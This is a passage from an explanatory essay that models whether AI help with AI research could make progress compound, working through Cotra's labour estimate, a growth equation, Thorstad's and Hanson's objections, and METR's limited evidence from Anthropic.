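Cotra's estimate starts from the two reasons AI models improve. Companies use more computing to train them, and researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing. If each has supplied half of the improvement, and computing grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. If methods supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for the uncertainty in METR's figures.

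Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

$$\text{progress in methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing for experiments}}$$

With the same computing power, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Keeping up that pace takes even more, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She estimates that about 10 times the labour is needed, though this is very uncertain. She compares this to every researcher doing ten days' work each day. That would help much more than having ten times as many researchers, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times the work of one person.

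The amount of labour needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If methods must improve 2.5 times as fast, 6 times as much labour is needed when labour counts for half of the research, 4 times as much when it counts for two-thirds, and nearly 16 times as much when it counts for one-third. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, only about 3 times as much is needed if methods supply half the growth and labour counts for half of the research.

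Cotra finds some support in informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji in a chat program, and they judged their own productivity rather than the company's progress.

### When gains compound

A faster pace isn't necessarily a pace that goes on getting faster. Let $S$ be the level of AI software, $R$ the amount of research effort, and $a$ a constant. Economists often describe progress with an equation like this:

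$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of $S$. The number $\lambda$ says how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and $\beta$ says how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. Now suppose that AI does the research, and that software twice as good does twice as much of it. Then $R$ is proportional to $S$, and the growth rate is proportional to

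$$S^{\lambda - \beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If $\lambda$ is smaller, software keeps improving but the growth rate falls. With $\beta = 1$, each doubling of $S$ multiplies the growth rate by 1.32 if $\lambda = 1.4$, and by 0.81 if $\lambda = 0.7$. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of $S$ | $\lambda = 1.4$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.7$ |
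|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| Third | 7 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Sixth | 3 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| All six together | 40 months | 72 months | 129 months |

In the left-hand column, the time between doublings shrinks so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a little over four years, as in the equation for Yudkowsky's seed AI with $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta = 1.4$. In the right-hand column, AI still improves 64-fold in under 11 years without anyone adding effort, which would be a great deal of self-improvement but not an explosion.

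A shortage of chips can move a laboratory from the left-hand column to the right-hand one. If experiments count for half of the research, as in Cotra's calculation, and the computing power for them stays fixed, only half of the research effort grows with $S$. That cuts the effective $\lambda$ from 1.4 to 0.7. Better software might offset some of this by allowing more experiments on the same chips.

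### Returns to research in people and machines

Thorstad's main objection to the singularity hypothesis is that good ideas become harder to find, which corresponds to a large $\beta$ in the formula. He draws on a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, which found that keeping up the usual pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

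The same figures can also support the case against a slowdown. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, a roughly million-fold increase, while research effort had to grow only 18-fold to keep this going. If the chips had done the research themselves, in proportion to how good they were, effort would have grown a million-fold, far more than enough. Ideas did become harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved, and in the formula $\lambda$ was about five times $\beta$.

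This doesn't refute Thorstad, because AI software may behave quite differently from chips, and a chip that is twice as good doesn't do twice as much research. But he would need to show that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, not just that it grows.

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations spread across the whole economy. A self-improving AI project would have to outdo everyone else combined while still relying on their inventions. On this view, a single project's $R$ depends mainly on other people's work and hardly rises with the project's own $S$.

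Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools for its own use and planned to build better tools with them. The team invented the mouse and showed an early form of linked text, but it never raced ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had not changed the team's brains, so the loop was too weak to take off. Today's AI laboratories have a stronger loop, because their tools do a large share of the thinking as well as the typing, but they still buy their chips from other companies and learn from each other's models. Hanson's objection is much weaker against the possibility that the whole industry accelerates at once.

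Human science might seem to be the natural test of whether $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. Hall relied on its roughly exponential growth when he argued that a scientific community has no upper limit. But a discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists, at least not quickly. The number of scientists has grown because populations grew and governments paid for more of them. If research effort grows at a steady rate $n$ for such outside reasons, the equation settles down to

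$$\text{growth rate} = \frac{\lambda n}{\beta}$$

With $n$ at 4 per cent a year and $\beta = 1$, knowledge grows by 5.6 per cent a year if $\lambda = 1.4$ and by 2.8 per cent if $\lambda = 0.7$. Growth is steady and exponential in both cases, so we can't tell from the shape of human science's past growth alone what would happen if each discovery also created new researchers, as it might with AI. That record therefore doesn't justify citing science as a precedent for an explosion, or citing its steady pace as evidence against one.

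A 2026 paper led by Tom Cunningham models this feedback to examine whether AI's help with AI research could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. METR published a note on it by Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in July. The paper appeared more than three months before METR's assessment, so it could not take the measurements from Anthropic into account.

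Even from those measurements, we can't tell whether $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. If $\lambda$ is 1.4 and $\beta$ is 1, the pace doubles with every two and a half doublings of $S$. But the pace could also have doubled just once, because coding agents became good enough for everyone at Anthropic to use or because the company spent much more on running them. In that case it might now stay where it is or slowly fall. According to Brinsa, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump, but a lasting change from one steady pace to another is not yet compounding.

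To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to compare the pace at several levels of $S$ and allow for changes in staff and computing. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, the closest thing to a measurement of $S$, but Anthropic redacted them.
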